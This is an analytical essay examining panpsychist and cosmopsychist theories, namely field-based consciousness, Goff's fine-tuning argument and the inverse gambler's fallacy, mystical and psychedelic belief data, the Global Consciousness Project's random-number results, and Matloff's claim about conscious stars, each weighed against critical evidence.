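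### A background field and the rhythms of the brain

Some authors want their theories to have observable consequences. Keppler and Shani identify their ocean of consciousness with the zero-point field, the electromagnetic activity that remains even in empty space at the lowest possible energy. They suppose that each of the field's modes of oscillation has its own elementary quality of experience. In the undisturbed field, the modes are out of step. A brain becomes conscious of something by resonating with a particular set of modes and briefly bringing them into step.

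Keppler and Shani therefore expect a conscious brain to show coherent activity over long distances, in patterns that keep forming and dissolving. Recordings of people and animals during conscious perception do show widespread synchrony. But neuroscientists already knew this and can explain it by the signals nerve cells send one another. Integrated information theory also predicts synchrony, without any cosmic field. So the recordings are consistent with their theory but don't support it over its rivals.

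Synchrony is not enough for consciousness either. In some epileptic seizures, large parts of the brain fire in step while the patient is unconscious. Keppler and Shani could say that this is the wrong kind of synchrony, but they would then need to specify the right kind in advance.

Keppler and Shani also argue that a rigorous description of the brain's patterns requires the mathematics of quantum physics. Even if it does, that would not show that the zero-point field helps to produce those patterns. They rely on stochastic electrodynamics, a minority approach on which matter behaves in quantum ways because it is in balance with this field. An ordinary atom would seem to be in balance with the field too, so it is unclear what sets a brain apart. A better test would look for brain cells that stay synchronized when no ordinary signal could be coordinating them. The recordings they cite show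 synchrony but do not isolate any contribution from the field.

### Sensation as an extra dimension

In *A Higher Dimension of Consciousness*, Jolij (2022) criticises a later version of Keppler's theory. Jolij asks why consciousness would belong to the electromagnetic field but not to the nuclear forces, and why only some electromagnetic interactions are conscious. Jolij proposes instead that sensation is a dimension of the universe.

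Physicists locate a particle by three coordinates in space, x, y and z, and a time t. Jolij adds a fifth coordinate, q, for its position in a space of all possible experiences. In this space, seeing blue is closer to seeing purple than to hearing a high note on a piano. All the particles involved in one of Anna's experiences can share a value of q, and the particles of a rock can have the value for no experience. The probability of finding a particle then becomes

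P(x, y, z, q, t) = |Ψ(x, y, z, q, t)|².

On this rule, a physical state fixes only how likely each experience is. Most materialists would deny this, since they think two people in exactly the same physical state must have the same experience. But it is hard to see how anyone could test this by asking people what they experience. If Anna's brain were in exactly the same state on two occasions, she would presumably give the same report both times, even if her experiences differed.

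The new coordinate, q, also has to avoid the problem of happy and sad electrons. If electrons in an atom could differ only in q, more than two could fit into the lowest orbital. To keep chemistry as it is, q would have to be the same for all of an atom's electrons or depend entirely on their known properties. It would then add nothing to physics, and Jolij's model would face the second half of Carroll's dilemma.

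Jolij thinks the model is most likely wrong and offers it mainly as an example of how panpsychists could make their claims falsifiable. Nobody appears to have tested it. The model is useful because Jolij writes q into an equation, which lets readers see where the idea might conflict with physics.

### Strømme's universal field

In November 2025, the journal *AIP Advances* published a paper by Maria Strømme, a professor of materials science at Uppsala University. According to Closer To Truth's *Strømme's Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field*, Strømme holds that consciousness is a fundamental field from which spacetime, matter and individual minds emerge, and that individual people are local variations in this field. In the university interview *Consciousness as the foundation* (Hulth, 2025), Strømme says that early quantum physicists arrived at ideas similar to those in the Bible,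 the Koran and the Vedas, and that modern science should now explore these ideas seriously.

According to a summary by forumNordic, the theory could be tested in quantum physics, neuroscience and cosmology, but future research still has to establish how its field, Φ, interacts with known physical fields. Until then, nobody can calculate what an instrument should register. O'Grady's proposal about the oldest light has the same problem.

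The interactions would be hard to add. Carroll argues that physicists would long ago have discovered any new field that obeyed the usual rules of quantum field theory and noticeably affected brains. Strømme could answer that Φ is the source of the known fields, not an additional field. But unless Φ changed how those fields behave, there would again be nothing to measure.

Physicists at Strømme's university objected quickly. In December 2025, Brenner and Zabzine's *Statement* announced that the Department of Physics and Astronomy distanced itself from the paper, and criticised the university's handling of the matter. Uppsala University's *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* (2025) carries a note, dated 13 May 2026, that *AIP Advances* had retracted the paper. The university took down the interview six days later. Its notes give no reason for the retraction. A retraction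 does not prove a theory false, but the paper can no longer be cited as a peer-reviewed result.

In the Swedish magazine *Forskning & Framsteg*, Brusewitz, Videgård and Parker (2026) argue in *Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar* that Strømme's theory deserves to be taken seriously. The philosopher Olle Lövgren, who had published a critique of the theory, replied to two of their arguments in *Nära döden-upplevelser ryms inom vanlig vetenskap* (2026). The first argument is that decades of research have failed to explain how brains produce consciousness. Lövgren answers that the past twenty years have produced at least three theories that neuroscientists can test. Even if all three failed, that would not favour Strømme's theory over dualism or any other alternative.

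Their other argument concerns people who nearly died and later described the room where doctors tried to revive them. Brusewitz and his co-authors say this should be impossible, because people lose consciousness 20 seconds after the heart stops and the brain stops working after three to ten minutes. Lövgren replies that brain activity continues close to death. By the defenders' own figures, a patient's brain would keep working for more than two minutes after the patient appeared unconscious. A report of the room would be strong evidence against ordinary explanations only if it included details the patient could not have heard, guessed or learned afterwards. Even then, it would not support a universal field over separate souls, since someone who believed in separate souls would expect the same report.

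## Fine-tuning as evidence that the universe aims at life

If experience is only what matter is in itself, no measurement can reveal it. But a universe that acted on what it knew might have left traces, and Goff thinks physicists have already found some in the constants of nature. These are numbers, such as the mass of the electron, that physicists have to measure because no theory predicts them. Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025), in *Cosmological fine-tuning*, count 31 of them, including some that describe how the universe began. Life seems possible only if certain constants lie within narrow ranges, a finding known as fine-tuning.

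### Two constants and their ranges

The cosmological constant measures the energy of empty space, which makes the universe expand faster and faster. According to Lewis and colleagues, stars and life could still have formed if it had been ten or even a hundred times larger. If it had been ten thousand times larger, matter would have thinned out before anything could form. Quantum theory seems to predict a value about 10¹²⁰ times the one astronomers observe. If every value from zero up to that figure were equally likely, the chance of getting one no more than a hundred times the observed value would be

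100 ÷ 10¹²⁰ = 10⁻¹¹⁸.

The second constant is the strength of the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives electrons and quarks their masses. If the field were too strong, protons and neutrons would not stick together and hydrogen would be the only element. If it were too weak, protons would capture electrons and turn into neutrons, and within about a minute the universe would contain no atoms. Lewis and colleagues estimate that less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the range the standard model permits would allow any real complexity.

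These results are fairly secure at the extremes. A universe containing only neutrons would have no chemistry, so we can rule out life there without assuming that all life is like ours. The exact limits of the ranges are less certain, because a change in one constant can partly offset a change in another.

Inferring a small probability from a narrow range is much harder. Nobody has seen the constants take other values, so nobody knows which values were possible or how likely each one was. If a constant could have had any value up to infinity, even a very wide life-permitting range would be an infinitely small part of the possible values. The philosopher Robin Collins replies that we should consider only the values whose effects physicists can work out. John Leslie compares this to a bullet hitting one of a few flies in the middle of a large bare patch of wall, which takes a precise shot even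 if flies cover the rest of the wall.

Leslie's comparison deals with the infinite range, but it still assumes that the bullet could have landed anywhere on the bare patch. Why Evolution Is True objects that the constants may have their values for some reason nobody yet understands, in which case they might never have been able to differ. The figure of 10¹²⁰ might also just mean that the quantum calculation is wrong.

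### A universe that chooses its constants

Something can be very improbable without needing a special explanation. Goff (2018) gives the example of pebbles on a beach in *Did the universe design itself?* Any exact arrangement of the pebbles is extremely improbable, but we look for someone who arranged them only if they spell a word. He thinks life-permitting constants are like the word, because life has great value. He accepts that if life's value were only a matter of human preference, fine-tuning would not need explaining.

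His explanation, which he calls agentive cosmopsychism, is roughly this:

1. The universe as a whole is a conscious subject.
2. It can recognise what is valuable and act for that reason.
3. During its first 10⁻⁴³ seconds, which current physics cannot describe, the laws had their general form but the constants did not yet have fixed values.
4. The universe represented the complete future consequences of every choice open to it.
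5. It chose constants that would allow intelligent life, because such life is valuable.

In 2017 Goff described the universe's consciousness as a mess without thought or reason. He changed his mind because such a universe could have arrived at the right constants only by a fluke. On his newer view, the universe knew billions of years ahead which constants would lead to living things, and used that knowledge to choose them.

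Goff made the argument more general in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). His "value-selection hypothesis" is that some of the constants are as they are because they allow a universe containing things of significant value. According to Curran's *Consciousness all the way down* (2024), Goff's book leaves room for a creator of limited power but settles on a universe that fine-tunes itself. In a March 2024 post for Oxford University Press, Goff was still defending "cosmic purpose in the absence of God".

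By the end of that year Goff had moved towards religion. Sam Woolfe's *A Response to Philip Goff's 'Limited God Hypothesis'* (2024) notes that Goff now preferred the limited God, which had been one of several options in the book, along with the idea that we live in a simulation. In *A God of Limited Power*, Goff argues for a good God who may have been unable to create intelligent life except through evolution. The 2025 paper with Lewis and Barnes discusses "a pantheistic God of limited power", which again identifies the designer with the universe.

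### What happens when a multiverse is added

Some invented numbers show how such an argument works. A hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before we take fine-tuning into account, and a likelihood, which is how probable life-permitting constants would be if it were true. Suppose the purposive universe has a prior of one in a million and a likelihood of 0.1. Chance, meaning a single universe whose constants nobody chose, has almost all the remaining prior but a likelihood of only one in ten billion. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

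purposive universe: 0.000001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

chance: about 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The first product is 1,000 times the second, so the probability that the universe is purposive rises from one in a million to about 99.9%.

Now add a multiverse, a vast collection of universes with different constants. Give it a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.5, which are also invented. Its product is 0.005. The new probability of the purposive universe is its own product divided by the sum of all three:

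10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.005 + 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.00002.

The purposive universe then has a probability of two in 100,000. This is 20 times higher than before fine-tuning was considered, and about 1,000 times higher than the probability of chance, but the multiverse has almost all of the probability. Showing that chance is a bad explanation is therefore not enough, because the result also depends on every other explanation, including ones that nobody has thought of.

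The likelihood of 0.1 is also questionable. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that we know what human designers tend to do, but have no idea what a very different kind of designer would want. Goff replies that an agent who recognised what is valuable, and had no irrational desires, would probably try to bring it about. This answers Sober only if life is valuable regardless of what anyone wants, so the argument again relies on objective value.

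In 2018 Goff assumed for the sake of argument that a multiverse would explain fine-tuning, but objected to the enormous number of unobservable universes. He also argued that in the kind of multiverse many physicists favour, most observers would be brains that formed by chance out of disorder and lasted only briefly. The fact that we live in a large and orderly universe would then count against the multiverse. He accepts that its defenders could adjust their theory to avoid this. With the invented numbers, the objection would have to reduce the multiverse's likelihood from 0.5 to 0.00001 for the purposive universe to match the multiverse.

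### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Goff now argues that fine-tuning is no evidence for a multiverse. If he is right, the multiverse should have the same tiny likelihood as chance, and the probability of a purposive universe goes back to about 99.9%.

Suppose a woman walks into a casino, sees a man roll a double six and concludes that he has been playing for hours. A long session makes it more likely that he rolls a double six at some point, but not that he rolls one when she walks in. This mistake is called the inverse gambler's fallacy. Ian Hacking in 1987 and Roger White in 2000 argued that people who infer a multiverse from fine-tuning make the same mistake, and *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (Goff 2024) defends the charge. If only one of n equally likely sets of constants permits life, the chance that our universe has that set is 1/n, however many other universes there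 are.

One difference is that the woman could have seen any roll, whereas nobody could have observed a universe without life. Whether this matters depends on the details. Suppose Anna is asleep while an unknown number of people each roll a pair of dice once, and someone will wake her if anyone rolls a double six. With one player, her chance of being woken is 1/36, or about 3%. With 36 players it is about 64%, so waking up is evidence that there were many players. Suppose instead that every sleeper has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Anna's chance is then 1/36 however many other players there are, so waking up is not evidence about their number.

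White and Goff think that our situation is like the second case. If another universe had got the right constants instead of ours, other people would have existed there, and we would not have existed. The sleepers exist before the dice are rolled, but we did not exist before our universe, so Goff adds a case without this difference. A doctor having a breakdown rolls two dice and fertilises an egg only if they land on a double six. The person who grows from that egg has no reason to conclude that many other doctors rolled dice too.

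*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell 2021) gives the main answer. Suppose there is either one universe, labelled "One" on the outside, or two, labelled "One" and "Two". Ben lives in One but cannot see the label. The chance that One contains life is the same whether or not Two exists. But Ben knows that his own universe contains life without knowing which universe it is, so the chance that One contains life does not settle how he should treat this evidence.

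Drawing conclusions from fine-tuning requires a theory of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Isaacs and colleagues apply the three leading theories and find that, on all of them, life in one's own universe is evidence for a multiverse. They also prove, under some idealised assumptions, that any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions gives the same result. On one of the three theories, however, the evidence is just that we are alive, and learning that life required fine-tuning doesn't strengthen it.

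*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* defends Hacking and White by arguing that we should take the existence of our universe for granted and ask only what its fine-tuning adds. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether there will be one universe or two, and that this happens many times. The tosses that lead to two universes will produce about twice as many universes of every kind, including inhabited ones, as the others. An inhabitant might therefore think two universes twice as likely as one. But if she had already allowed for the larger number of universes of every kind, she would learn nothing more about how many there are from finding hers inhabited.

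This dispute is still open, but it does not settle whether the multiverse is preferable to the purposive universe. If the mere existence of our universe favours a multiverse, that support should also count in the comparison. Goff denies that its existence favours a multiverse, because infinitely many other universes could have existed instead, and any finite number of universes would leave ours just as improbable. His claim that, even if it did, the evidence would be our universe's existence and not its fine-tuning is stronger.

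White also accepts that independent evidence for a suitable multiverse would undermine the argument for a designer. Some physicists think they have part of this evidence. They support eternal inflation, the theory that most of space never stops expanding extremely fast and that universes like ours form in it as separate bubbles. String theory might allow about 10⁵⁰⁰ different versions of physics in those bubbles. But string theory is speculative, and there is no direct evidence that physics differs from one bubble to another.

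### How the early universe could have foreseen life

Even if there is no multiverse, Goff's explanation requires a universe that was able to fine-tune itself for life. A post on Why Evolution Is True asks how it adjusted the constants. A comment under that post adds that the universe would have to process information, not just be conscious, to know how to produce life. No one has identified anything in the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds that could have stored a representation of the future, let alone of a separate future for every possible choice.

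Goff answers that the ability might be basic, as theists suppose God's knowledge is. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and physicists cannot give a mechanism for their most basic laws either. But those laws are usually much simpler than a complete preview of cosmic history, and he admits that the representations make his theory considerably more complex.

He also suggests how the foresight might arise. If the universe directly understood its own powers, it would know which states it could produce next, which powers it would have in each of those states, and so what it could produce after that, and so on without end. This makes the foresight less arbitrary, but it assumes that having a power can include understanding everything the power could lead to, whereas a child can push over a domino without knowing where the millionth one will fall.

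Why Evolution Is True also accuses Goff of circular reasoning, because the universe is supposed to have chosen the same laws that limit it. Goff's distinction between the form of the laws and the values of the constants answers this objection, but it leaves the form of the laws unexplained, including why they allow life for at least some values of the constants.

### Whether this is theism under another name

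Parrish (2022) concludes in *Philip Goff's Cosmopsychism* that the theory is a version of theism and no simpler than belief in a perfect God. Snoke (2024), reviewing *Why?*, says its chapter on fine-tuning could have been written by William Dembski or Stephen Meyer, both prominent advocates of intelligent design. Goff has since called his designer God, largely conceding that the theory can be called theism, but whether it is simpler than belief in a perfect God is a separate question.

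Goff argues that theists posit a new kind of thing, an immaterial being that exists necessarily, in addition to a physical universe that exists contingently. His own view adds only new properties to a universe that everybody already believes in. This is a real advantage in simplicity, but one of the new properties is knowledge of the complete consequences of every available choice, which accounts for much of the complexity of the God hypothesis. Goff agrees with the theist Richard Swinburne that unlimited power is simpler than power with some particular limit, but he thinks the evidence of suffering outweighs this simplicity.

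In *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism*, the theologian Joanna Leidenhag (2021) objects that simplicity should decide only between theories that explain equally much. She thinks God would also explain why there is a universe at all. In *Should panpsychists be Christians?*, Goff (2023) replies that the universe might explain its own existence, and might have existed outside space and time before it caused the Big Bang. His view would then explain as much as theism does, but a mind that must exist and is outside space and time is very close to the supernatural being he wanted to avoid.

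*God, Fine-tuning and the Multiverse* proposes that a different pantheism, based on integrated information theory, explains fine-tuning better than traditional theism or the multiverse does. Integrated information theory is an awkward basis for a conscious universe, because its exclusion rule implies that the universe is not conscious if people are.

### Suffering and a designer of limited power

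We would not expect a loving and all-powerful God to create intelligent life through hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation, so this suffering counts heavily against such a God. It counts less against a designer who could do no better. Goff suggests that God may only be able to start with something simple and let it develop, in which case the choice was between evolution and no intelligent life. He also rejects an all-powerful evil God, because we would not expect such a being to allow so much good.

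If a theory doesn't specify the limits on the designer's power, however, it allows for designers too weak to set any constants and designers strong enough to prevent most pain, so it gives only a small probability to the universe we see. If it specifies exactly the limits that fit our universe, the theory's own prior probability is small instead, unless there is some independent reason to expect those limits.

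Goff calls the universe's highly ordered initial state the hardest part of fine-tuning to explain. A universe that could place its matter wherever it liked could presumably have made a much better world, so he proposes that it could choose the overall degree of order but not the arrangement. It might have created a quantum superposition of many equally ordered arrangements, one of which then came about at random. This proposal is consistent, but the only reason to believe in such an oddly limited power is that it would explain both the order and the world's suffering.

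The limits also have to explain why the universe does not help now. On Goff's account, everything that happens still depends on the universe's choices, within what the laws allow. Preventing a cancer might take only a choice about where one particle goes, and quantum laws leave such single events open, but they fix the probabilities of those events. Goff himself argues that a God who steered quantum events away from these probabilities would violate the laws of physics just as much as one who broke a deterministic law. If the universe is bound in the same way, it could have used its foresight to choose the constants, but it cannot use it to make cancers rarer than the laws predict.

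## Mystical experience, random-number experiments and star motions as evidence

Fine-tuning is at best evidence about what the universe did in its first moments. People have also claimed to find signs of a wider mind at work today in mystical experiences, the output of random-number generators and the motions of stars.

### Agreement among mystics

One night in 1872, the Canadian psychiatrist Richard Maurice Bucke was riding home in a cab through an English city when a flame-coloured cloud seemed to surround him. At first he thought a nearby street was on fire, then he realised the light was in himself. Moments later, he wrote, he saw that the universe was a living presence and not dead matter. In *Cosmic Consciousness* (1901) he collected similar cases, including those of the Buddha, St Paul and Walt Whitman.

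William James discussed Bucke in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), and was struck by how alike mystics of different centuries and religions sounded. The philosopher Walter Stace later tried to identify what their experiences have in common. As *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* summarises his view, mystics find that reality is at bottom a unity, which lies beyond what we perceive and is in some sense conscious and sacred. Albahari relies on such reports when she argues for a universal consciousness without a subject. The argument is roughly this:

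1. People in many traditions, some of whom knew nothing of one another, report experiencing a unity that underlies everything.
2. The experience seems to them to reveal a fact, as seeing does. James called this its "noetic quality".
3. When independent witnesses agree, the best explanation is usually that they have met the same thing.
4. So there probably is a unity of the kind they describe.

The third step fails if the witnesses would have agreed even if their claim were false. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, but photographs show that it is the same size, so the agreement is evidence only about human eyesight. Mystics also have similar brains, and many reach mystical states by similar methods, such as fasting and long meditation. If these methods stop the brain from keeping track of where the body ends, people will feel at one with everything whether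 or not the universe is conscious.

Users of the drug DMT also agree with one another. *Computational spirits* describes a study of 36 DMT experiences, 34 of which involved meeting a sentient being. Users describe such beings as gods, aliens, reptiles and "machine elves". Most people attribute this to DMT's effect on the brain. Anyone who does so needs a further reason to treat reports of cosmic unity differently.

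A defender can point out that ordinary sight also depends on people having similar brains, but we can check sight in other ways. If Ben says that a bridge is open, Anna can walk across it. Nobody has found a similar check on whether everything is one consciousness.

Mystics also agree less than they first appear to. Some report meeting a personal God who remains distinct from them, others report that everything is a single self, and many Buddhists report finding no self at all. In 1978 the philosopher Steven Katz argued that a mystic's tradition shapes the experience itself, not only how the mystic later describes it. James accepted that mystics disagree about what their experiences mean. He thought mystical states rightly carry authority for the people who have them, but that nobody else has to accept what they seem to reveal.

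Mystical experiences may not be authoritative even for the person who has them. During such an experience, Anna might notice no boundary between herself and the world. But she may have failed to notice a boundary that was there, just as a walker in thick fog may fail to see a fence. She can reasonably conclude that a person can have experience without the usual sense of being a separate self. This makes Albahari's idea of consciousness without a subject a little easier to understand, but it does not show that such consciousness exists outside people, or that Anna's experience really had no subject.

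### Beliefs before and after psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs often produce experiences like Bucke's, so researchers can ask people what they believe before and after one. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues surveyed 866 people recruited before a psychedelic ceremony or retreat. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "Mind, consciousness, or soul is a fundamental quality of all things". Nine of the statements made up a score for non-physicalist beliefs.

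The before-and-after comparisons include only 122 people. Four weeks after the ceremony, their views had shifted away from physicalism by 0.33 standard deviations, and after six months by 0.46. These figures are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, 0.46 would mean about two thirds of people had moved away from physicalism and a third towards it. Among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before, the figure at six months was 0.73.

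This survey had no comparison group, and people who felt that the ceremony had changed them may have been more likely to keep answering. The other people at the ceremony may also have influenced participants' beliefs as much as the drug did. Beliefs shifted more in participants who had felt emotionally in tune with the others, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they usually conformed to their peers.

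Timmermann and colleagues therefore added similar questions to a randomised trial with 59 depressed patients. Thirty of them took two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with daily placebo pills. The other 29 took two 1 mg doses and a daily antidepressant, escitalopram. After six weeks the psilocybin group had moved away from physicalism by 0.45 standard deviations, while the escitalopram group had not clearly changed. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.041 in a test that looked for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial used a shorter questionnaire without the statement about mind in all things, so it is not evidence about panpsychism.

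Another problem is that the main score counts agreement with panpsychism as a move away from physicalism. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* objects that this opposition is inadequate, since panpsychism comes in physicalist, idealist and dualist versions. Strawson, for example, regards panpsychism as the only realistic form of physicalism, but agreeing with it would have made him score as less of a physicalist.

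A larger survey found much bigger changes. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, questioned 1,606 people about a past psychedelic experience. The percentages who agreed that various things are conscious, or can be, were as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | 34 | 80 |
| Plants | 26 | 61 |
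| Natural objects such as rocks | 8 | 26 |
| Man-made objects such as chairs | 3 | 15 |

Many respondents evidently thought the universe was conscious but rocks were not, which is closer to Fechner's world soul than to panpsychism about particles.

These numbers don't measure how often psychedelics change people's beliefs, because Nayak and Griffiths invited only people who said that a psychedelic had changed theirs. The survey had no comparison group, and respondents had to remember what they used to believe, on average about eight years after the experience. Only 80% reported having believed beforehand that they themselves were capable of conscious experience, so their memories or their understanding of the questions seem doubtful.

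Belief in free will and in superstitions, such as unlucky black cats, hardly changed. Other studies have linked belief in free will to the attribution of consciousness, so Nayak and Griffiths take the steady belief in free will as a sign that respondents were not just reporting the changes they thought the researchers wanted. But respondents could have guessed that the researchers wanted changes in beliefs about consciousness without guessing the same about free will.

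Later evidence is weaker still. A commentary on *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* reports that Nayak and other colleagues followed people over time and found little or no change in their metaphysical beliefs. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* cites a 2021 survey of philosophy professors that found no association between such beliefs and psychedelic use. Psychedelics may well change what some people believe about consciousness, but nobody knows how many people or by how much.

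### When a cause of belief is also a reason

If a blow to the head makes Ben believe it is raining, he may be right, but the blow would have given him the same belief on a dry day, so his belief is no evidence of rain. Similarly, if psilocybin would make people feel that the universe is conscious whether or not it is, the feeling is no evidence either way. Nayak and Griffiths say that their findings neither support nor undermine the truth of the beliefs.

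A physical cause does not by itself discredit a belief. Anna's glasses help cause her belief that a distant sign reads "Exit", but the belief also depends on the sign, since she would have seen something else if it had read "Entrance". The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested that a person might have to be slightly "cracked" to have peepholes into a world beyond the senses. A psychedelic could in principle help a person perceive something real, as Anna's glasses do, and a brain scan taken during the experience could not rule this out.

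However, Anna can walk up to the sign and check. Psychedelic visions would deserve similar trust if they regularly supplied facts that people could not have learned otherwise and that others could then confirm. A drug could also help someone think of a good argument. If a mathematician thinks of a proof while taking LSD, her colleagues can check it sober, and the proof is the reason to believe the theorem. The feeling that the universe is conscious usually comes with neither a checkable fact nor a new argument.

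Some people defend these beliefs by saying that they benefit the people who hold them. In Timmermann and colleagues' survey, people who moved further from physicalism also tended to report larger gains in well-being. But a false belief can also be comforting, and Timmermann and colleagues suggest that the gains might come from holding old beliefs less rigidly.

### Random numbers during world events

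Since 1998, the Global Consciousness Project has tried to detect a shared mind using a worldwide network of electronic random-number generators. Psi Encyclopedia's *Global Consciousness* reports that the network had 75 generators in the early 2000s and ten by April 2026. Each one produces 200 random bits a second and records how many are ones, which averages 100. The project hypothesizes that their output will depart from chance when an event grips many people at once.

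Between 1998 and 2015 the project tested this on 500 events, including terrorist attacks, natural disasters and celebrations. The procedure, as *Determining that the GCP is a goal-oriented effect* describes it, was as follows:

1. The project's director, Roger Nelson, or one of his collaborators picked out an event that seemed engaging and global enough.
2. Nelson chose a start time and an end time and wrote them in a registry.
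3. He then downloaded the data for that period.
4. A standard test measured whether the generators had tended to stray from 100 in the same direction at the same moment. It gave each event a score, z, which would average 0 by chance with a standard deviation of 1.

The project combined the scores of all k events into one:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) ÷ √k

By chance, Z should also lie near 0, usually between −2 and 2, but it reached about 7. The Institute of Noetic Sciences' *Research Projects* puts the odds against this at more than a trillion to one. The effect per event was tiny, however. With 500 events, a Z of 7 means an average score of 7 ÷ √500, or about 0.31, and a single event would score at least that high by chance nearly two times in five.

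Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the total. The weak point is that people chose the events and their times. The world's attention to an earthquake has no obvious beginning or end, so Nelson had a good deal of freedom in setting the times. Critics asked for a fixed rule for selecting events and times automatically, but nobody ever used one.

### Bancel's reanalysis

Peter Bancel worked on the project's data for more than a decade, hoping to find evidence of a global consciousness. In *A study of heterogeneity in parapsychological databases*, he concludes that the strong overall result does not confirm that one exists. He thinks all the evidence points to "an experimenter selection effect".

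The most striking evidence is what the generators did just before and after the events. Suppose that their scores in six successive hours were

−1, −2, +2, +3, −1, −1.

These add up to zero, as expected of random numbers. Someone who placed the event in the third and fourth hours would get +5 and leave −5 in the hours on either side. There is no reason to expect a field of consciousness to push the neighbouring hours below chance. If it spread beyond the chosen times, it should have raised them. Bancel found that the scores dipped on both sides of the events, and that the dips began very close to the chosen start and end times. There were no dips for events where the project had always used a whole calendar day, so that nobody could adjust the times. For all the others, the dips cancelled the effect completely.

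Bancel also tested about eight sets of events that the project had not used, including large earthquakes, plane crashes, 800 big rock concerts, 164 World Cup matches and the weekly prayers of Christians and Muslims. None showed an effect. Patterns that he and Nelson had found in the earlier data faded when he added six more years.

The design of the generators is a further difficulty. Each generator flips half of its bits in a fixed pattern to remove faults such as a bias from a warm circuit. If a field pushed every bit towards 1, the flipping would turn half of them into zeros and the average would stay at 100.

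Bancel thinks the experimenters chose good times through a paranormal sense of how the results would come out, which replaces one extraordinary claim with another. He does not conclude that anyone looked at the data early. A more ordinary explanation would be that the data somehow influenced the choice of times, but the registry should have prevented this, and nobody has shown that it failed. The dips are still evidence that the choice of times produced the effect, however the experimenters made it.

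Nelson disagrees, arguing in *Weighting the Parameters* that the data have features no experimenter was aiming for. The effect seems to be strongest in the local afternoon and weakest in the middle of the night, when people are asleep. For smaller events, generators far apart seem less closely linked than those near one another. These patterns would be good evidence for a field if they held up in new data. But Nelson and Bancel found them by searching data they already had, and a long enough search will turn up some patterns by chance.

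The same concern applies to a more recent claim. Radin (2025), in *New Year’s Eve as a Case Study in Experimental Metaphysics*, reports that the generators behaved unusually around midnight on New Year's Eve between 1998 and 2025, especially in time zones with many people. This event at least has an obvious time. Radin's first analysis found a swing in the scores that was not unusually large (p = 0.104) but unusually close to midnight (p = 0.0028). Multiplying the two gives 0.00029, the chance of a swing at least as large and at least as close. But a larger swing further from midnight could have looked just as impressive. If the two measures are independent, the chance of a product this small is about 0.0027, nine times higher.

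Radin obtained a much smaller p-value, 0.00000048, by combining five other measures of order in the data. There are many ways to choose and combine such measures, and the data already existed. A new network became the project's main source of data in 2023, so Radin could now choose one analysis in advance and apply it to future New Year's Eves.

Even if the effect were real, it would be about human attention. Nelson expects it to depend on whether people are awake, and Radin on how many people live in a time zone. Midnight on 31 December matters to people who use a particular calendar, but there is no reason it should be significant elsewhere in the universe. Finding information about human crowds in the generators' output would be an astonishing discovery, but it would not be evidence that the universe has a mind.

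### Stars that steer themselves

The physicist Gregory Matloff set out to test an idea from Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), in which stars are conscious and partly choose their own paths. In *Can Panpsychism Become an Observational Science?* (2016), Matloff supposes that a field of "proto-consciousness" fills space and acts on matter through the bonds in molecules. Hot stars have no molecules, because heat breaks them apart, but cooler stars such as the sun have some in their outer layers. If Matloff is right, stars with molecules might move differently from stars without them.

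Astronomers describe a star's colour by its B−V index, which compares its brightness through a blue filter and a yellow-green one. The index is low for hot blue stars and high for cool red ones. Matloff puts the first signs of molecules in stars at a B−V of about 0.55. In 1950 the Soviet astronomer Pavel Parenago reported that the motions of stars change with colour up to a certain point and then level off, a break now called Parenago's discontinuity. Matloff places this break at a B−V of about 0.45 to 0.5, and says that cooler stars circle the galaxy about 20 kilometres a second faster than hotter ones.

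He suggests a star could steer with a jet of gas. If a young star shot out 20% of its mass in one direction at 100 kilometres a second, the recoil would change its speed by about 0.2 × 100 = 20 kilometres a second. He also mentions psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by will alone.

The standard account does not need stars to have minds. Dehnen and Binney, in *Local stellar kinematics from Hipparcos data*, studied 11,865 stars measured by the Hipparcos satellite and found the break at about 0.62. Their explanation has three parts:

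1. Stars form on nearly circular orbits. Over billions of years, the gravity of gas clouds and spiral arms scatters them, so the velocities of an older group are more spread out.
2. Blue stars burn out quickly, so any blue star we see is young. Moving from blue to red, the average age of the stars rises.
3. Stars redder than the break live longer than the galaxy's disc has existed. None of them has had time to die of old age, so their average age is the same whatever their colour, and the curve levels off.

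Scattering also changes how fast a group travels round the galaxy, but in the opposite direction to Matloff's claim. Dehnen and Binney found that a group lags behind a circular orbit by about

σ² ÷ 80 kilometres a second,

where σ is the spread in its velocities towards and away from the galaxy's centre. For blue stars with a B−V of 0.2, σ is about 20, so the lag is 5 kilometres a second. At the break σ is about 38 and the lag is about 18. The cooler stars are therefore slower on average. The likeliest source of the disagreement is that astronomers usually plot the sun's speed relative to each group of stars. A passenger on a fast train sees a slow train fall behind more quickly than a fairly fast one, so a higher number on such a plot means a slower group. The mistake has spread: *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also describes the discontinuity as cooler stars moving faster.

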